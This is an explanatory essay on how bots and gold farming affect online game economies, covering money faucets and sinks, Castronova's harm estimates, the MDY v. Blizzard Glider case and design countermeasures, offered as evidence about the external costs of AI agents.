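# What bots in online game economies show about the external costs of AI agents

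## How an online game economy works and what bots do in it

Game bots are programs that play accounts in online games with little or no human input. They work mostly in massively multiplayer games, where thousands of people share one persistent world and trade what they find or make in it. Many bots are run for profit. They collect the game's currency, and their owners sell it to other players for dollars or yuan, usually against the rules of the operator, the company that runs the game. The operator can see and change everything in the game's world. Operators have used that power against bots for more than two decades by closing accounts, restricting and taxing trade, and in some games selling currency themselves.

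An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions towards a goal for a person or firm, its principal. Such agents now act in markets and services that many other people use, and an agent that serves its principal well may still harm those other people. Bots have caused the same problem in online games since the 1990s, in economies where the game operator's computers handle every trade.

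### Faucets and sinks

A new player in Ultima Online, a medieval fantasy game that opened in 1997, began with a small amount of gold and almost nothing to sell. To get more gold, the player killed monsters and took what they carried, or dug up ore and made it into weapons. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999) describes two legitimate ways that gold entered the world: monsters carried it, and computer-run shopkeepers paid it out for goods. Gold left the world when players bought things from those shopkeepers, especially expensive house deeds, and when they paid rent on automated vendors that sold their goods while they were away.

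Designers call a rule that creates currency or goods a faucet, and a rule that destroys them a sink. Trade between players is neither. If one player pays another 500 gold for a shield, the total amount of gold stays the same. Lance Stites, discussing the economy of the game Aion with Game Developer, compared it to a bathtub whose faucet never stops running. Without a drain, he said, "the inflation would be extreme".

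Goods also have faucets and sinks. Most items in Ultima Online began as monsters' loot, and shopkeepers and players who crafted supplied the rest. Swords wore out, spells used up their ingredients, unskilled tailors wasted cloth, and the server deleted whatever lay on the ground for more than a few minutes. Some rules turn goods into money. When a player sold a shirt to a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper might destroy it, and in the later version of the game the player received newly created gold for it.

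Matching the inflow to the outflow is hard. The designers of Ultima Online first tried a closed loop, in which a fixed stock of resources went into monsters and items and returned to the stock as the items wore out. The loop failed because players hoarded items; one character kept over ten thousand identical shirts in a house. The stock ran out, the game could no longer create monsters and their loot, and players complained that the world had become boring. The designers then replaced the loop with a system that created new resources at a roughly constant rate and permanently removed whatever wore out.

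*Death And Taxes*, by a player, Mel 624 (2023), examines the daily figures that Jagex published for RuneScape, the British game it runs. These figures imply that the game created about 201 billion coins a day and destroyed about 113 billion, a net gain of about 88 billion. The largest faucet was a set of machines that convert unwanted items into coins, which supplied 46 per cent of all new money. A spell that does the same job supplied another 12 per cent. Coins from dead monsters, the faucet a newcomer would think of first, also made up about 12 per cent.

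According to Jagex's *Reduced Death Costs & Raptor's Rampage Event!* (2023), more than 60 per cent of the coins removed from the game went on fees that players pay when their characters die. Jagex wanted to cut those fees by at least 80 per cent because they discouraged players from trying dangerous fights. By Mel 624's estimate, the cut alone would have raised net coin creation to about 144 billion a day. Jagex therefore introduced a 2 per cent charge on sales in the same update, and projected that it would remove 86 billion coins.

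The charge fell on sales through the Grand Exchange, RuneScape's central market. Other games have auction houses, where a seller lists goods and any player can buy them. Such a market lets a player sell a thousand pieces of ore without finding a buyer in person, which is convenient for people and more so for bots. It also gives the operator a place to put a sink. Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game, began taxing Grand Exchange sales at 1 per cent in December 2021, according to MMO Fallout's *OSRS Begins Taxing Grand Exchange* (2021), and later doubled the rate to curb inflation. PC Gamer's *American RuneScape players are recreating the Boston Tea Party* covered the increase and the protests. An automatic system spends part of the revenue on items that Jagex has chosen, then deletes them. That part of the tax is a sink for goods only, since the coins go back to the players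 who sold the items.

### Bots, gold farming and costs to other people

The simplest bots replay human input. Simpson described Ultima Online players who recorded a series of mouse movements and clicks, called a "macro", and let it run to make goods in large quantities.

Gold farming means producing game currency or goods to sell for real money, and people do it by hand as well as with bots. In *Pay-to-Win Power*, Zheng (2026) describes a worker at a Chinese studio, called Joker, who gathers herbs in World of Warcraft Classic while the character's pet kills monsters nearby, and who earns roughly 480 to 950 dollars a month. Real-money trading is the sale of game currency, goods or accounts for real money outside the channels the operator allows; Jagex calls it real-world trading. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008) reports that a buyer could get 5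 million RuneScape coins for around 20 dollars in mid-2008. Botting and real-money trading overlap, but some players run a bot only to advance their own character, and people playing by hand produce plenty of the gold for sale.

An externality, or spillover, is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the activity or trade that caused it. Raph Koster, a designer who worked on Ultima Online, describes an example from earlier, text-only games in *A brief history of botting*. Designers of these games match the supply of monsters to the speed at which people play. Bots kill monsters faster than people do, so fewer remain at any moment for everyone else. A player who logs on for an hour and spends half of it looking for something to fight has lost that half hour, and can't recover anything from the bot's owner because the two have no dealings with each other.

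A pecuniary externality works only through prices, so one party's loss is another's gain. Suppose bots bring so much ore to market that its price drops from 10 coins to 6. A person who mines by hand now earns 4 coins less on every piece, and the armourer who buys it saves the same 4 coins. Economists distinguish this effect from other externalities because it shifts wealth between people without, in itself, making the group poorer. Counting the miners' losses but not the armourers' savings would overstate the harm. The miners may still have a fair complaint about how the wealth is distributed, particularly if mining is the part of the game they enjoy and it no longer pays for anything. The same bot can also cause losses that don't work through prices, such as when it empties hunting grounds.

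### From a new account to a delivered order

Game gold reaches buyers through a supply chain of several separate businesses. The fullest description of this chain is in *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a 2011 World Bank report based on interviews with people in the trade and a survey of Chinese producers.

A farm first needs accounts. It can buy the game and pay the subscription like any other customer, or it can buy "black accounts", which hackers have stolen from players. Black accounts cost much less, but the operator may find and close them sooner. Farms treat replacing closed accounts as a normal business cost. A producer in China who serves American buyers must also play on American servers. Because operators may block Chinese internet addresses, the producer needs equipment or a service in the United States to connect through.

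In a manual farm, people sit in rows and play the game themselves. The World Bank gives the example of a studio near Changsha whose ten employees usually work over 60 hours a week. A bot farm runs several copies of the game on each of many computers, with a bot playing each copy, and needs perhaps a tenth of the staff. Heeks compared the remaining workers to machine-minders, who step in when a player, a moderator or an event in the game interrupts the routine. The characters specialise, with hunters killing monsters for coins and loot, gatherers mining or cutting wood, and producers turning raw materials into things that sell.

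A farm has good reason to move its gold off the characters that earned it, because a single ban would remove all of it. Other characters, called "bankers" or "mules", store the gold and carry it to where the farm needs it. Large gifts between strangers look suspicious, so farmers disguise them. In one technique that Zheng describes, a farmer lists a nearly worthless item in the auction house at an inflated price, so that the payment looks like an ordinary purchase. The farmer pays the auction house's usual fee to launder the money this way.

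The sale takes place outside the game, on a website. Retailers advertise in the game's chat channels, which annoys nearly everybody, and on search engines, where in 2011 an advertisement next to the phrase "wow gold" could cost 6 to 8 dollars per click. Wholesalers sometimes stand between producer and retailer and absorb swings in demand. In Zheng's more recent account, the large companies act mainly as intermediaries. They take the buyer's payment, look for the solo farmer with the best rate on the right server, and tell that farmer to fill the order. A character then meets the buyer at an agreed spot in the game and hands over the gold, or sends it by in-game mail. The intermediaries give no refund if the operator later bans the buyer.

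The World Bank report breaks down a typical 100-dollar order of World of Warcraft gold. The payment service PayPal took 2 dollars and the retailer took 30. The studio received the other 68, of which about 23 went to the worker who had harvested the gold. Bots appeal to studios because they can reduce that labor cost. If a tenth of the staff could produce the same output, wages on the order would fall to a little over 2 dollars, though the owner would have to pay for computers and perhaps replace more accounts.

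The same report contains a rare estimate of who supplied the market. One industry expert suggested that manual farms produced 30 per cent of the currency that retailers sold, bot farms produced 50 per cent, and hackers stole the other 20 per cent from players. This is one informant's guess, with no method given, and it is fifteen years old, so it cannot serve as a current figure. The distinction between farmed and stolen currency is still useful, because farmed coins usually come from a faucet and add to the game's money supply, while theft only takes existing coins from another player.

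### Two effects on prices

Economists write the link between money and prices as

MV = PQ

where M is the amount of money, V (velocity) is the number of times an average coin changes hands in a given period, P is the average price, and Q is the quantity of goods sold in that period. Each side measures total spending, so the equation is true by definition. It yields a prediction only with some further assumption, for instance that V and Q stay where they are when M grows.

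In a game with 100 million coins that each change hands five times a month, players spend 500 million coins a month. If they buy 50 million items, the average price is 10 coins. Bots that kill monsters might add 20 million coins. If nothing else changes, players then spend 600 million coins a month on the same 50 million items, and the average price rises to 12. If the bots instead mine ore and sell 10 million extra pieces, they create no coins, so players spend the original 500 million coins on 60 million items, and the average price falls to about 8.3.

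When both kinds of bot are active, 600 million coins buy 60 million items, so the average price is 10 coins again. Players would still notice a difference, because ore would be cheap and items that bots cannot gather would cost more than before. A steady price index is therefore weak evidence that a game has few bots.

Depending on the rules, a bot that gathers goods can also become a source of coins. In RuneScape, once an item's market price falls to what the game's conversion machines pay for it, owners will convert it. The price then stops falling, and the surplus becomes new money. Something similar happened in Ultima Online, where players made clothing in bulk to train their skills, macros made much more, and the prices of many basic goods fell. When shopkeepers refused to buy more shirts, players reported the refusal as a bug. The designers gave in and had shopkeepers create gold to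 buy the surplus, but limited purchases to perhaps ten items an hour so that nobody could script an endless income. Simpson judged that the resulting inflation went almost unnoticed. The game's destructive inflation came from a bug that let players copy gold, after which many returned to barter.

Selling gold for dollars adds no coins to the game, but it may raise V because the buyer usually wants to spend at once. It also creates a second price, that of the game's currency in real money. Bots run around the clock and make gold more plentiful, which lowers this price and leaves human gold farmers with less for each hour of work. Three of the four gold farmers Zheng interviewed said they regularly report suspected bots to the operator. The farmers' loss is largely a pecuniary externality, since gold buyers pay less. Bots are only one possible cause of a fall in a currency's value. Game currencies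 lost 85 per cent of their value against the dollar between 2005 and 2009, which Heeks, writing in Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits*, attributed to too many entrepreneurs entering the market.

Prices inside a game are just as hard to trace to a single cause. In EVE Online, a space game with a currency called ISK, mineral prices fell by about 52 per cent in the year to February 2026, ship prices by 21 per cent and ship module prices by 13 per cent, according to CCP Games' *Monthly Economic Report* (2026). A blog post, The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026), concluded that more mining had made ships cheaper. Extra Q should lower prices, and mining by bots would have the same effect. But CCP Games' January report had linked the rise in mining to changes in a recent expansion of the game, and velocity was falling too, which also lowers prices.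 In March, CCP Games recorded a 17 per cent jump in the ISK flowing from faucets, yet every price index kept falling. A month's extra inflow is small compared with the stock of money that players have built up over many years.

### From hand play to scripts and language models

People sold game goods for real money before bots did the work of obtaining them. Heeks traces the first cash payments to 1987, among players of text-based games known as multi-user dungeons. Players of these games began automating play for convenience. Their basic terminal program mixed what they typed with the game's output, so they wrote better programs that could also send a command in response to a line of text. A player could have a healing spell cast whenever a companion was hurt, or type "autohunt fisherman" to travel to the target automatically. Koster recalls a fellow player who ran three characters at once,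 two of them scripts; one was called Mirror because it did to others whatever they did to it. The builders of one game put rooms that destroyed visitors' equipment along common autohunt routes. Players of graphical games later used macros, and by 2011 the World Bank was describing whole offices of computers controlled by bots.

All of these programs work only in situations that someone has foreseen. A script that clicks on a rock will keep clicking the same spot after the game's operator has moved the rock. The World Bank judged the bots of 2011 too crude to level up a customer's character in the popular games of the day, so people still had to do that work. An agent built on a language model takes its goal in ordinary words, reads what is on the screen, and chooses the next step, so its owner need not write new instructions for every game or change of rules. It can also answer another player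 who asks what it is doing. But each of its decisions requires far more computation than a script's, which matters when the product is a few cents' worth of gold. These differences in skill and cost leave open whether such agents crowd, devalue and disrupt shared worlds as scripts have done.

### What makes games useful as evidence

Edward Castronova, an economist who studied game economies early on, called them "Petri dishes" in Marketplace's *Online gamers, don't skip Econ 101* (2006) because they let economists run experiments on a whole society that would otherwise be impossible. Simpson had similarly argued in 1999 that a game lets researchers measure everything and control the variables in an economy that is still complicated enough to be interesting. Every coin and sword is an entry in the operator's database, and the operator can log each transaction. Outsiders can see some of this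 data. CCP Games offers the raw figures behind its monthly reports for download, and Jagex has announced that it will share data on completed trades with the RuneScape Wiki, where players can follow prices over long periods.

Rules in games also change for everyone at a known moment, so an analyst can compare the week before a change with the week after. Jagex's notice *Unbalanced Trade Removal* began, "From this moment on, no unbalanced trades may be made," and restricted lopsided exchanges on every server to stop real-world trading. Governments usually announce tighter market rules months ahead, and firms adjust at different speeds, which makes the same comparison harder.

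Before-and-after comparisons are seldom that clean, because operators often change several things at once. When Jagex introduced its 2 per cent charge, it cut death fees in the same update, so a before-and-after comparison captures the combined effect. Published numbers can also be wrong. A chart in CCP Games' report for November 2025 implied that EVE Online's money supply had shrunk by 4 per cent in a month. The Nosy Gamer (2025) checked the data file behind the chart and found 2,614.5 trillion ISK instead of 2,379.4 trillion, which meant a rise of 5.5 per cent. Even a complete log of trades does not show which traders are bots. The operator has to infer that from behaviour, so any count of bots depends on how accurate those inferences are.

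## The case for keeping bots out

When a player buys gold from a farm, both sides get something they want. Operators who ban these sales, and players who support the ban, object that the sales harm everyone else in the game. Other players pay for a world in which characters grow rich and strong through play, and they enjoy it less when someone gets ahead with a credit card or a program that runs overnight. They have no say in the sale, so on this view the operator has to protect them by prohibiting botting and real-money trading and paying to enforce the ban.

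### Putting a price on the harm

Castronova, the economist who compared games to Petri dishes, had earlier used eBay sales of game items to estimate what players of the fantasy game EverQuest earned. Quiggin (2005), in *The Everquest Economy*, reports the estimate as $3.42 an hour. Castronova (2006), in *A cost‐benefit analysis of real‐money trade*, then estimated what such sales cost people who don't take part in them.

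Castronova's model links two markets. In the first, farms sell game goods to players for real money, with ordinary supply and demand. In the second, the operator sells subscriptions. Trade in the first market makes the game less enjoyable for other players, which lowers what they would pay for a subscription. Castronova compared the damage to what happens in a game of Monopoly when some players trade properties for real dollars.

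He measured the loss with consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Suppose a subscription costs 15 dollars a month and a player would pay up to 20, a surplus of 5 dollars. If gold trading spoils the game enough that the player would now pay only 17, the player keeps subscribing but loses 3 dollars of surplus a month. Another player, who would have paid 16 dollars and would now pay only 13, quits. That player loses 1 dollar of surplus a month, and the operator loses 15 dollars a month in fees.

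The external cost is the sum of these losses. If each of 100,000 players lost 36 dollars a year, the total would be 3.6 million dollars. Castronova estimated it at "several million dollars per 100,000 users per year", or tens of dollars per user. He concluded that there was a prima facie case for governments to help protect games from gold farming.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Castronova simulated the size of the effect and wrote that a solid dollar figure would need more data from the industry. If the average loss in the example were 50 cents a month instead of $3, the total would drop to $600,000. The model also covers real-money trading in general, so it does not isolate the harm from bots.

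Castronova's analysis of real-money trade in game goods supports reducing the trade but not banning it completely, even if his assumptions are accepted. *Virtual Economies, Virtual Experiments* (2007), a blogger's summary, describes how he divided the gains and losses among trading businesses, their customers, other players and game companies. He assumed values for how strongly subscriptions and costs respond to the trade. He found that the efficient amount of trade was below the level of the time but above zero, because some buyers gain more than everyone else loses from their purchases. A complete ban would need a further justification, perhaps that game companies can't tell the less harmful sales from the rest.

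Quiggin suggested that if players care about having more than others, anyone who buys a powerful sword outside the game harms everyone who didn't by lowering their standing. But a student who has ten hours a day to play also lowers other players' standing, and few people would ban the student. The argument therefore works only if players have agreed to compete on time and skill but not on money.

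### The Glider report

Castronova made a more detailed case against bots as an expert witness for Blizzard Entertainment, the operator of World of Warcraft. The dispute was over a bot called Glider. Judge Callahan (2010) recounts its history in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, a federal appeals court opinion. Michael Donnelly, a programmer who played the game, wrote Glider in March 2005 and began selling it that summer through his company, MDY Industries, for 15 to 25 dollars. A user chose where the character should hunt and could then leave the computer. In September Blizzard launched Warden, which searches a player's computer memory for bots, and banned most Glider users. MDY altered Glider so that Warden only occasionally detected it, and charged 5 dollars a month for extra protection. By September 2008 MDY had sold 120,000 licences and taken in 3.5 million dollars.

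In report excerpts published by the legal blog Virtually Blind (2008), Castronova's main economic argument is that bots reduce normal players' income while the prices set by the designers stay fixed. Players pay set amounts of gold for repairs, travel and horses, which Blizzard chose on the assumption that a normal player earns gold at a certain rate. Part of that income comes from selling materials to other players. In his example, a casual player returns from a hunt with 6 gold and one Essence of Water, an armour ingredient that Blizzard meant to be worth another 6. Bots collect so many of these materials that their price collapses, so the player earns less towards a horse whose price hasn't changed.

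Take a mount that costs 100 gold and a player who gathers two herbs an hour. The number of hours needed to buy it is

T = F / (q × p)

where F is the fixed price of the mount, q is the number of herbs gathered in an hour, and p is the price of a herb. At 10 gold a herb the player earns 20 gold an hour and needs 5 hours. If bots push the price down to 4 gold, the player earns 8 gold an hour and needs 12.5 hours for the same mount.

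Much of this loss is a transfer to buyers, who save 6 gold on each herb. The example therefore shows only that bots hurt people who earn their gold by gathering. Castronova was concerned about casual players, who find one or two valuable materials in a session and count on selling them.

Bots also bring in coins, which has the opposite effect. If the extra gold doubled every market price, the herb would rise from 4 gold to 8, and the mount would take 6.25 hours to earn. Inflation makes a fixed charge easier to pay, so the result depends on whether bots add proportionally more goods or more money. A crackdown can even cause the squeeze that Castronova blamed on bots. *Virtual Economies, Virtual Experiments* describes how the operator of Final Fantasy XI removed billions in currency along with thousands of gold traders' accounts. Prices fell but the game's fixed charges did not, so all but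 the richest players found those charges harder to pay.

Castronova expected the damage from bots to compound. Players who fall behind buy gold, the extra demand raises its dollar price, and more people run bots to supply it. Earnings from ordinary play then drop further. The smallest order at IGE, a large gold reseller, was 300 gold for about 15 dollars, the same as a month's subscription. One order would pay for three of the mounts in the example, which made buying tempting, but a player who needed an order every month would pay twice as much to play and might quit. The cycle is limited, however, because the extra bots' gold pushes the dollar price back down and makes the next bot less profitable.

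### Harms that prices do not capture

Some of the report's other claims would hold even if prices stayed the same. A player who has gained two or three levels while others have gained twenty may decide that the game is unfair and leave without learning that the others used bots. Blizzard was also selling an immersive fantasy world full of people, and bots cannot hold a conversation or play a role. In complaints Blizzard gave the court, one player said they couldn't finish a quest because two bots were in the way, and another described a team battle with 6 humans and 34 Gliders on each side.

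Blizzard counted 465,000 complaints about bots between December 2004 and March 2008, or about one for every twenty of its ten million subscribers. It said it spent $940,000 a year responding. Several thousand complaints named Glider, which both sides agreed was the main bot in the game. The complaints are good evidence that many players minded bots, but a poor measure of how much those players lost, because one person could complain several times and Castronova thought many others suffered without knowing the cause.

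Koster also argued that bots put pressure on everyone else to use them. He imagined the Baja 1000, an off-road race in Mexico, with robotic drivers that never tire. Once the robots began to win, every owner would have to install one or give up hope of winning. He thought nobody would care to watch the resulting race among programmed cars. Koster recalled intense social pressure to bot in earlier games, because nobody likes being worse at something than everyone else. When many players use bots, they can ruin the activity they all came for, even though each player's choice is sensible.

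The report's clearest dollar figure is for Blizzard's lost subscription fees. Castronova estimated that a casual player takes 480 hours to reach the top level, or about 8 months at 2 hours a day, while a bot running day and night takes 20 days. Blizzard therefore loses about 7 months of fees at $15 a month, or $105 per Glider user. It claimed about $10.5 million in lost subscriptions, which equals $105 for each of the roughly 100,000 copies MDY had sold at the time. This calculation assumes that every buyer ran Glider around the clock, would otherwise have stayed for the full 8 months, and left on reaching the top level, though many players think the interesting part of the game begins there. Even if those assumptions held, the lost fees are money that Glider users kept, so they are a poor measure of the harm to other players.

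### MDY v. Blizzard

On October 25, 2006, Blizzard representatives went to Donnelly's home and threatened to sue unless he stopped selling Glider and handed over his profits. MDY sued first, that same day, asking a federal court in Arizona to declare that Glider broke no law. Blizzard countersued for copyright infringement, circumvention of its security and interference with its contracts.

Blizzard's copyright claim relied on the fact that a computer copies World of Warcraft from its hard drive into memory whenever someone plays. Blizzard argued that its licence allowed this copying only for players who kept to its terms, which by then banned bots. On that reading, every session with Glider infringed Blizzard's copyright, and MDY was liable for helping. The trial judge agreed in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc. et al* (Campbell, 2008). In 2009 he entered a judgment of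 6.5 million dollars, a sum both sides had accepted on the basis of his rulings, and barred MDY from distributing Glider.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the copyright ruling on appeal in December 2010. Callahan's opinion distinguishes a condition, which limits what a licence permits, from a covenant, which is only a promise. If a licence allows one copy of a book and the licensee promises not to read the last ten pages, making a hundred copies infringes the copyright, but reading the ending only breaks a contract. The court held that Blizzard's rule against bots was a covenant, and that using Glider violated none of Blizzard's exclusive rights under copyright. Otherwise, Callahan reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement.

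Blizzard did win on circumvention. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits selling tools that get around a technical measure controlling access to a copyrighted work. Warden controlled access to the live game on Blizzard's servers, which the court treated as a copyrighted work in its own right. It did not control access to the game's code or its individual images and sounds, which were already on the player's hard drive. MDY was liable because it had marketed Glider as a way past Warden, even though its customers infringed no copyright. The court added that the law can protect a measure even if it is easy to defeat. Another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, had earlier read the same statute to require a link to infringement.

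The third claim was that MDY had wrongfully induced players to break their contracts. Campbell had ruled for Blizzard on this too, calling MDY "an exploiter, not a competitor" because it offered no game of its own and profited from breaches of Blizzard's agreements. The appeals court sent the question back for trial. Blizzard's terms had not explicitly banned bots when Donnelly wrote Glider, and MDY had evidence that Glider helped people with limited motor skills keep playing. MDY also said that its customers were a small fraction of players and had little effect on the rest. Callahan listed the flooding of the game's economy as part of Blizzard's evidence but did not decide whether it had happened.

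After the ruling, an American operator could still close a bot user's account or sue the user for breach of contract. Contract damages generally cover only the actual loss, which for one player might be about the price of a few months' subscription, while copyright law would have allowed up to 150,000 dollars per work. An operator could also sue companies that sell ways around detection, which was a stronger option but open only to operators that run something like Warden. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011), a law firm's commentary, notes that the court left fair use and antitrust defences for later cases.

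### Whether a fragile design excuses the bots

In *MMO Economies Suck* (2008), a quick reply to Castronova's report, a game developer accepted the economics but rejected the conclusion. The developer argued that designers had fixed prices assuming nothing would go wrong, and that they should repair their own mistake instead of suing outsiders. The developer considered fighting bots an ordinary cost of running a game, like customer service.

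This reply is partly persuasive, because Blizzard set the price of the horse and could have changed it. But some rules are worth having even if they are easy to break. The organisers of a road race could redesign the course to make robot drivers useless, but that might spoil it for human drivers. If the race is better with a rule that people must drive, someone who secretly uses a robot gains at the expense of those who follow the rule. The developer did not defend such people, and thought operators should ban cheats and stop them however they can.

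Bot sellers also respond when game companies improve their detection. Engadget's *The Lawbringer* (2010) recounts that MDY, which made the bot Glider, paid $18,000 for information about improvements to Warden, Blizzard's detection software. MDY also let a gold-selling website resell Glider. Donnelly, MDY's founder, wrote in an email that he wanted to make detection "bad business" for Blizzard. He was counting on the company's fear of banning innocent customers.

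## The case for changing the rules that make bots pay

Blizzard and MDY could have gone on altering Warden and Glider for years, because players still wanted what Glider produced. Some designers and players think operators cannot win this contest while their own rules make botting worthwhile, so they want operators to change those rules. They argue that if a game rewards long, repetitive work and lets players freely transfer what they earn, someone will automate the work and someone else will buy the result.

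### Why a bot makes money

Ramin Shokrizade, a game economist, sold EverQuest goods for real money in 1999 and later campaigned against the trade. In *What Killed the MMOG?* (2017), he measures game income in units, each equal to what a casual player earns in an hour. In his example, a well-run bot costs 2 to 2.50 dollars an hour to operate and makes 50 units an hour, which sell for 5 dollars. A player who earns 10 dollars an hour at work can therefore buy 100 hours of game income with one hour's wages, and Shokrizade expects many people to do this even if it is illegal.

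The bot's hourly profit is

profit = q × p − c

where q is the number of units the farm makes and delivers in an hour, p is the price of a unit, and c is the hourly cost, including replacements for closed accounts. At the higher cost, Shokrizade's bot earns 50 × $0.10 − $2.50, or $2.50 an hour. Bans raise c. An operator can also reduce q by redesigning the game, or reduce p by giving buyers a lawful source of gold. This bot would stop making money if its output fell below 25 units an hour or the price fell below 5 cents.

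His cost figure looks high. A $15 subscription spread over a month of continuous play comes to about 2 cents an hour, so computers, staff and lost accounts would have to make up nearly all the rest. If bots are cheaper to run than he thought, the rules would have to change much more to drive them out.

Critics of the rules disagree about what is wrong with them. *MMO Economies Suck*, a developer's reply to the Glider report, is mainly about who is responsible. The developer recalls that when cheaters ruined Diablo by altering game data in their computers' memory, the industry decided that the game's makers had built it badly and would have to work differently next time. The reply does not propose a particular design.

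Nick Yee, who studies online games, blamed bots on the "grind", the long repetitive work players must do to advance. Yee's *A New Game Model* describes bots in Ragnarok Online that picked their targets, carried loot back to town, answered chat messages by key word and disconnected when a staff member appeared. Most players disliked them, but the bots also gathered rare ores and cards, many of which Yee thought would cost several times more without them. If the operator removed the bots and changed nothing else, ordinary players would find those goods harder to get. Yee suggested a game in which everyone could script a whole village of characters, so that players would spend their time on strategy instead of the grind.

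Koster doubted that any design would end the appeal of bots, since people automate chores elsewhere in their lives. He pointed out that World of Warcraft allows add-ons that even keen users of automated text-game clients would once have called cheating. He wanted each game to have its own rules on how much help is acceptable. Shokrizade was much less tolerant, arguing that farmers add a lot to the supply of goods but little to demand, because they sell whatever equipment they can and wear the rest. He thought operators had given in to them, then damaged their games further by selling advantages themselves.

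### Less to automate and less to hand over

Quiggin noted that people buy game goods partly because the early stages of a game are less interesting than the later ones, so the trade is a sign of a design flaw. *What do bots tell us about MMORPG design?*, an essay on Game Developer, similarly argues that few people want a program to play the parts of a game they enjoy. It suggests making tasks more fun, matching rewards to effort, or making repetition useless. For example, if one wolf in ten carries a valuable item, the game could show players which wolf has it and make that wolf hard to kill, so that nobody needs to kill the other nine.

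The essay also proposes letting characters train while their owners sleep, outside the visible world, where they can't take monsters from anyone else. EVE Online has a similar system. Characters learn skills in real time whether or not anyone is playing, so a bot can't speed up their training, as a commenter on Koster's history of botting pointed out. But characters still earn money and equipment through play, which bots can automate. Software now recognises images easily, so the essay's other idea, using tasks such as image recognition to defeat bots, is out of date.

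Koster proposed removing the statistics from equipment. He wrote in *DeRMTingWoW* that players buy gold to complete collections, keep up with friends, or get equipment they need for the next part of the game, and he blamed the last of these for most of the trouble. If armour and swords contributed no more than 1 per cent of a character's ability, players could own them as trophies or tools but would not need to buy them to advance. One reader replied that people bought gold in Guild Wars too, probably for prestige items such as a 65,000-gold suit of armour that protected no better than one for 6,500. Koster was content to leave that trade alone. Another reader thought the change would lose World of Warcraft many subscribers, because they kept playing at the top level to improve their equipment.

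Operators can instead restrict what players hand to each other. Many games already "bind" certain items to the character who obtains them. In *Preventing asymmetric trade*, the blogger Tobold (2009) argued that the operator can't see dollars change hands but can see and block the gold that moves in return. Tobold wanted to replace the auction house with a computer-run merchant that buys goods and resells them at a slightly higher price. As its stock of an item grows, the merchant lowers both prices. Strangers could no longer choose whom they traded with or what they paid, so a farm couldn't deliver 5,000 gold by "buying" a piece of copper ore from a customer. Guild Wars had already used such a merchant for years to trade raw materials.

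Koster had criticised an earlier version of this plan. A computer can't reliably distinguish a friend's gift from a farmer's delivery. In *Digging more into RMT*, Koster also listed ways around the rule. A buyer could pay a stranger dollars to follow and heal the buyer's character. If the game blocked gold transfers, players could use some common trinket as money. A check on prices would also miss goods that were worth much more to players than their price in the game. Tubs of black dye in Ultima Online were priced at about one gold coin, the same as other dyes, but sold on eBay for hundreds of dollars. He concluded that an operator could eliminate real-money trading only by stopping all interaction between players.

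One of his readers pointed out in reply that operators only need to make large-scale trade unprofitable. People who order gold from a website expect quick delivery and would probably not put up with a complicated series of swaps. In the profit equation, q is only what the farm delivers, so a rule that obstructs delivery can reduce q even if the bot gathers as much as before.

Habitat Chronicles' *KidTrade* (2004), a design by the game developer Randy Farmer for a children's game, takes this idea much further. Players have no currency and swap one item for another on an anonymous market. The market hides each type of offer until enough players have made it, which stops an eBay seller from directing an item to a particular customer. Paying members receive random items at a steady rate no matter how long they play, so a bot gains nothing by running all night. Players may lend a toy to a friend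 for perhaps 20 minutes, but they can't give it away. Farmer had not tested the design in a working game.

Jagex has used narrower restrictions. Its *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* reported that most gold farming in RuneScape took place on disposable free accounts, and announced limits on what new free accounts could give away. Jagex's *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017) proposed that players complete quests before using certain traps and shops that bots favoured. After each ban, a farm would have to repeat the quests on the replacement account. To avoid shutting out legitimate players who choose not to fight, Jagex planned to let a creature in one quest flee and drop a feather, so that they wouldn't have to kill it.

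The designers of Path of Exile, an action game, deliberately kept trading inconvenient. Players could easily find an item on a website, but had to contact the seller in the game to buy it. Path of Exile's *Trade Manifesto* (2017) warned that a few bots could do large economic damage if they were able to buy without talking to anyone. The designers also expected easy trade to give players more useful equipment, so that monsters would have to drop less of it. The studio later made trading easier. MeinMMO's *For 12 years, fans have demanded better trading* reports that players of the sequel can buy from sellers who are offline. Buyers must pay a fee in gold, which is meant to ensure that people really play the characters they trade with.

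### Selling the currency officially

An operator can instead accept that some players will pay for gold and let them buy it from other players. CCP Games introduced a token for this purpose, PLEX (originally short for Pilot's License Extension), in EVE Online in 2008, according to The Nosy Gamer's *New Changes To PLEX?* (2025). Blizzard later adopted a similar system for World of Warcraft, described in its *Introducing the WoW Token*.

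Suppose Ann has money but little time, and Ben has more gold than he needs. Ann buys a token from Blizzard for 20 dollars and lists it in the auction house. The game quotes her a gold price based on supply and demand, and guarantees she will receive that amount even if the price changes before the token sells. The price started at 30,000 gold, according to Blizzard Watch (2015), and was roughly the same for everyone in a region. Ben buys the token with gold. He can't resell it, but he can redeem it for 30 days of play without paying dollars.

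The sale creates no gold. Ben's coins go to Ann, and the token disappears when he redeems it.

The scheme should undercut farms because Ben earned his gold while playing for fun. Under a complete ban, he would have to risk his account to sell it. With tokens, he and thousands of players like him can compete with businesses that pay for computers and staff. Ann also has reason to prefer tokens, since illicit sellers may steal her account or keep her money, and the operator may ban her for buying from them. Engadget's *EVE introduces "Hours for PLEX" reactivation scheme* (2011) describes PLEX as a way to avoid these risks. In the example above, Ann gets 1,500 gold per dollar. If she would take the risks only for 2,000, a farm has to charge a quarter less than the official price.

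ArenaNet, the studio behind Guild Wars 2, went further and claimed that such an exchange leaves companies no profit motive for running bots. Its president, Mike O'Brien, argued in GamesBeat's *ArenaNet president discusses careful monetization of Guild Wars 2* (2012) that players can trade gold for things in the official store but never for cash. That is true only on the exchange, because a farm can still sell gold for cash on its own website. The exchange lowers the price the farm can charge but doesn't put it out of business.

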